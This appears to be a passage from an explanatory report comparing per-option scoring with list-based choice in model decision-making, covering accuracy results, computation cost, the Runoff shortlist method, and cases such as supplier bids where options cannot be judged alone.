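Results from other models suggest that separate scoring can be nearly as accurate as choosing from a list if the developer trains for it. Teng and colleagues' separate scorers averaged 79.5% for Gemma and 78.0% for Qwen, while the same models trained to choose from a list averaged 80.4% and 77.9%. But on a benchmark that the training data did not cover, separate scoring was 3.6 and 4.1 points behind.

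*Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) found that separate scoring was 2.8 points ahead in a small model with 32 million parameters, on a scale that corrects for guessing and with about the same amount of training computation. The advantage appeared only when training started from a reranker, a model already trained to judge one document at a time against a query. When training started from a general text encoder, Stekel found no clear difference. Jev's loss of 8.7 points may therefore reflect how well Jev answers yes/no questions rather than a drawback of separate scoring in general.

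Separate scoring can take more computation. Stekel's version needed 5 to 13 times as many passes through the network because it reprocessed the whole text for each option. Teng and colleagues avoided this by processing the shared text once, and their method was slightly faster than listing the options.

*Consider, Then Choose* describes a compromise called Runoff, which narrows the list and then compares only the top few options. *Rigel-Ladon* explains that Runoff scores each option alone to make the shortlist. If the shortlist has a fixed length, an added option can affect the final comparison only if it makes the shortlist. The method therefore protects against irrelevant options but not against strong or cleverly designed ones.

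Some questions can't be answered one option at a time. Teng and colleagues give the examples of "none of the above" and "the odd one out". The supplier decision is partly like this, because whether a price is good depends on what else the firm could pay. Scoring each bid separately works best if the prompt gives a fixed standard, such as a budget and a delivery deadline. Without one, the model has to guess what a reasonable price is, and its scores would depend on that guess instead of on the other bids.
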